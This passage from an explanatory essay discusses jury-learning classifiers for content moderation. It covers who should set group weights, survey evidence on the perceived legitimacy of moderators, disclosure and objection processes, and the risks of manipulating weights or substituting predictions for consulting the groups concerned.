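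When a verdict depends on the weights, a chatbot can abstain by declining to answer or giving a neutral reply. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) points out that letting a model abstain implicitly assumes that a more accurate fallback exists. If a comment filter has no human reviewers, abstaining means either leaving up all the comments it abstains on or taking them all down. Abstaining could also affect groups unequally. If verdicts about group C depend on the weights more often than other verdicts, a chatbot that abstains whenever the weights matter will decline questions about group C more often.

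### Who should choose the weights

A developer understands the model's errors best, but its choice may apply to many platforms with different users. A platform knows its own community, though it has a commercial interest in the result. The people affected by the outputs have the most at stake, but someone must decide who speaks for them, and groups may disagree about one another's shares. A representative panel avoids leaving the choice to any one of these parties. However, if group A holds 60% of the seats and decisions need a simple majority, A's members can set the weights alone.

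Surveys of content moderation offer some evidence about which decision-makers people would accept. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans to rate hypothetical bodies that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. Participants had to suppose that they disagreed with the body's decision, since that is when people are most likely to question its authority. These are the estimated ratings of its legitimacy on a scale from 1 to 7:

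| Decision-maker | Rating |
|---|---|
| Three experts on the subject | 4.2 |
| Three people from a politically balanced pool | 3.6 |
| Three people from a nationally representative pool | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| Computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| Head of the company | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | 2.8 |
| Thirty people from a nationally representative pool, who pass a knowledge test and discuss the case | 4.2 |

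The larger jury matched the experts, and increasing it to 3,000 people brought no further benefit. Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, while Democrats did the reverse.

Whether people agree with a decision can affect how legitimate they find it more than who made it does. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users decisions about contested posts and said that contractors, an algorithm, experts or a jury of users had made them. On a legitimacy measure with a range of 20 points, experts scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 higher than the jury. The jury and the algorithm did not differ significantly. But decisions that participants strongly agreed with scored about 7.4 points higher than those they strongly disagreed with. When asked to compare the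 processes, 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views.

These results favour a fairly large panel that learns about the system and discusses the weights, perhaps with expert advice. They are only indirect evidence, because both studies asked about judging content rather than choosing weights, and their juries consisted of real people. People might consider a simulated jury as legitimate as a real one, or only as legitimate as an algorithm. Popularity also doesn't determine who has a right to decide, since a small group could have a good claim to more say even if most people opposed giving it more.

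### What to publish and how a group can object

Gordon and colleagues propose that any organisation using a jury-based classifier disclose the jury's composition. They also suggest putting the interface online so that anyone can try other juries. A useful disclosure would include how the organisation defined the groups, how many real people represent each one, the weights and the reasons for them, the combination rule and the cut-off. It should also give the prediction error for each group and the share of verdicts that depend on the weights. None of this requires publishing individual raters' records, which could reveal who the raters are.

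Gordon and colleagues compare objections to a jury's composition to a Batson challenge, in which one side in an American trial argues that the other removed a juror for a forbidden reason, such as race. Suppose a platform weights groups by their share of its users, which gives C 8%. C makes up about 15% of the country's residents, and its representatives can use the published figures to work out that the reply in the running example would count as harmful at that weight. They can then argue that the platform should weight groups by their share of residents, and show other verdicts that would change.

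A group might instead object that the platform drew its boundaries badly, that ten raters are too few to represent it, or that the model predicts its members' ratings poorly. These objections need different remedies, since raising C's weight would only make a bad prediction of C's views more influential. Someone other than the team that set the weights should hear the objection and have the power to order new ratings or a different weighting, so that the platform can't just note the complaint and carry on.

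### Choosing weights to get a wanted result

A developer who wants a particular verdict can look for a jury that produces it. In the running example, 12 of the 91 possible juries would pass the reply, including one with seven seats for A and five for B. The developer can also use the search for a counterfactual jury to find the least noticeable change that gives the desired answer. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner could deliberately leave out a relevant group, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist model.

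Defenders can reply that ordinary datasets allow the same manipulation less visibly. A developer can recruit raters from a place where most people share its views, and nobody will see a list of weights to question. Defenders could also argue that the same weights must apply to every output, so changing them to improve the verdict on one reply will also change verdicts on others.

That second protection is weaker for juries that change with the topic, because the developer can adjust one topic's jury without changing the others. A stronger safeguard is to fix the weights and the reasons for them before seeing any verdicts, and to publish every later change. Outsiders can then check whether a change followed a new argument or an inconvenient result.

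### Hiding a policy behind a simulated jury

A platform could also use a jury to avoid blame. When a user complains about a removed comment, the platform can answer that a diverse jury found the comment toxic, although no juror has read it. Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms might use jury learning to avoid taking a position on policy. The platform still decides who chooses the jury, which comments go to it, when to replace it, and whether a moderator can overrule it.

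The word "jury" may mislead people. Real jurors hear arguments and discuss the case, whereas each simulated juror's rating is predicted separately, without any discussion. In Martel and colleagues' survey, discussion made most juries seem more legitimate, so if a platform doesn't explain this difference, people may trust it more than they should.

The comparison still has some value, because users learn more from a list of whose votes counted and by how much than from a toxicity score of 0.9. Gordon and colleagues maintain that organisations remain responsible for their classifiers' decisions. A platform can make that responsibility clear by telling users that the votes are predictions, naming the team that approved the weights and letting users appeal to a person.

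### Replacing consultation with predictions

Once a model can predict what members of C would say, a company may see little reason to ask them. But the model can only predict answers to the question its raters were asked. Members of C might reject the rating scale, ask for a different product or change their minds after discussing an issue, and a predicted rating can't show any of this. People who took a job rating comments also didn't agree to speak for their group on later decisions.

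The danger is greater when the predictions come from a language model that has no ratings from the group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested whether describing a demographic group in the prompt moves a model's answers towards that group's real ratings. For models trained to follow instructions, the average effect was small, but the descriptions moved the models closer to some groups and further from others, especially minority groups. A company that used such a model as a cheap substitute for consulting minorities could therefore represent them worse than if it had left their identity out of the prompt.

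Supporters of prediction can answer that no panel could read millions of replies, so without predictions a group's views would have no effect on most of them. This justifies using predictions to extend a consultation to more cases, but not skipping the consultation. Members of C could help choose the groups, the question and the weights, then regularly rate a fresh sample of replies. If their ratings stopped matching the predictions, the company would have to collect new data before continuing to use the model on their behalf.
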